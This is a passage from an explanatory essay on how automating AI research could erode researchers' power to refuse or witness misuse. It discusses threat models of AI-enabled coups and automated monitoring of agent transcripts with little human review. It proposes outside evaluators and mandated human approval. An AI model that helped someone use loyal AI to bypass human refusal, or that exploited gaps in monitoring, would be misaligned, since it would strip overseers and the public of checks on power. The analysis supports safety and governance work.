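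That may be only a step toward the third outcome. If AI's judgement keeps improving, the few people who direct thousands of agents could go from indispensable to unnecessary within a couple of years.

### What happens to the power to refuse?

A company that can't manage without its researchers has to keep them willing to work. If AI agents could have kept developing OpenAI's models in 2023, the board could have accepted 700 resignations instead of reinstating Sam Altman.

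Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought make the general version of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and those people can refuse. AI systems that replaced them could be loyal to a single person, which would remove this limit on power. The paper focuses on someone seizing control of a country, but a chief executive who wanted to ignore a lab's safety rules would also benefit from replacing staff who could refuse.

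Researchers' leverage may grow before it disappears. If AI makes the best researchers much more productive, each training run will depend on fewer of them, so fewer would have to agree to refuse for the refusal to matter. Once AI can replace those few, their refusal will barely affect the company. Researchers who want lasting protections, such as guaranteed access for outside evaluators, should ask for them while their employers still need them.

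Employers have the opposite incentive. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* points out that companies could gain a decisive advantage by automating research first, which gives them strong reasons to remove people from the process. The possibility that staff might refuse to work is another reason.

Losing researchers' leverage would matter less than it sounds if they rarely use it for safety, and so far they rarely have. A lab without researchers would also still need chips, electricity, customers and permission to operate, and any of those could give someone outside the company a way to stop it. But these outsiders would usually know less about what was happening inside the lab, and most have no professional reason to care how a model is trained.

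AI systems might refuse too, if their developers train them to reject dangerous or illegal orders. That would help against an employee who misuses them, but it is a weaker check on the people who control the training, because they can change the model or use a different one. Copies of one model will also probably all object or all comply, whereas in a group of a thousand employees at least a few will object to almost any order.

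Employees are useful as witnesses even when they can't stop a project, and automation reduces what they see. In August 2026, Anthropic's AI agents made more than a billion decisions on its systems. According to IT之家, automatic monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a human reviewer. No company could read every transcript, and the automatic checks may work well, but a person who might have noticed something odd while doing the work is no longer there.

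Outside evaluators could replace some of these witnesses. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would need a right to publish their findings, since METR's experience at Anthropic shows how much redaction can remove.

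Governments could also require a person to approve each large training run. This rule would preserve some of the power to refuse only if the company couldn't replace anyone who said no. OpenAI says people still decide whether to scale, pause or release its systems. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for mandatory safety rules. Unlike a threat to resign, such rules would still work if the company no longer needed him.
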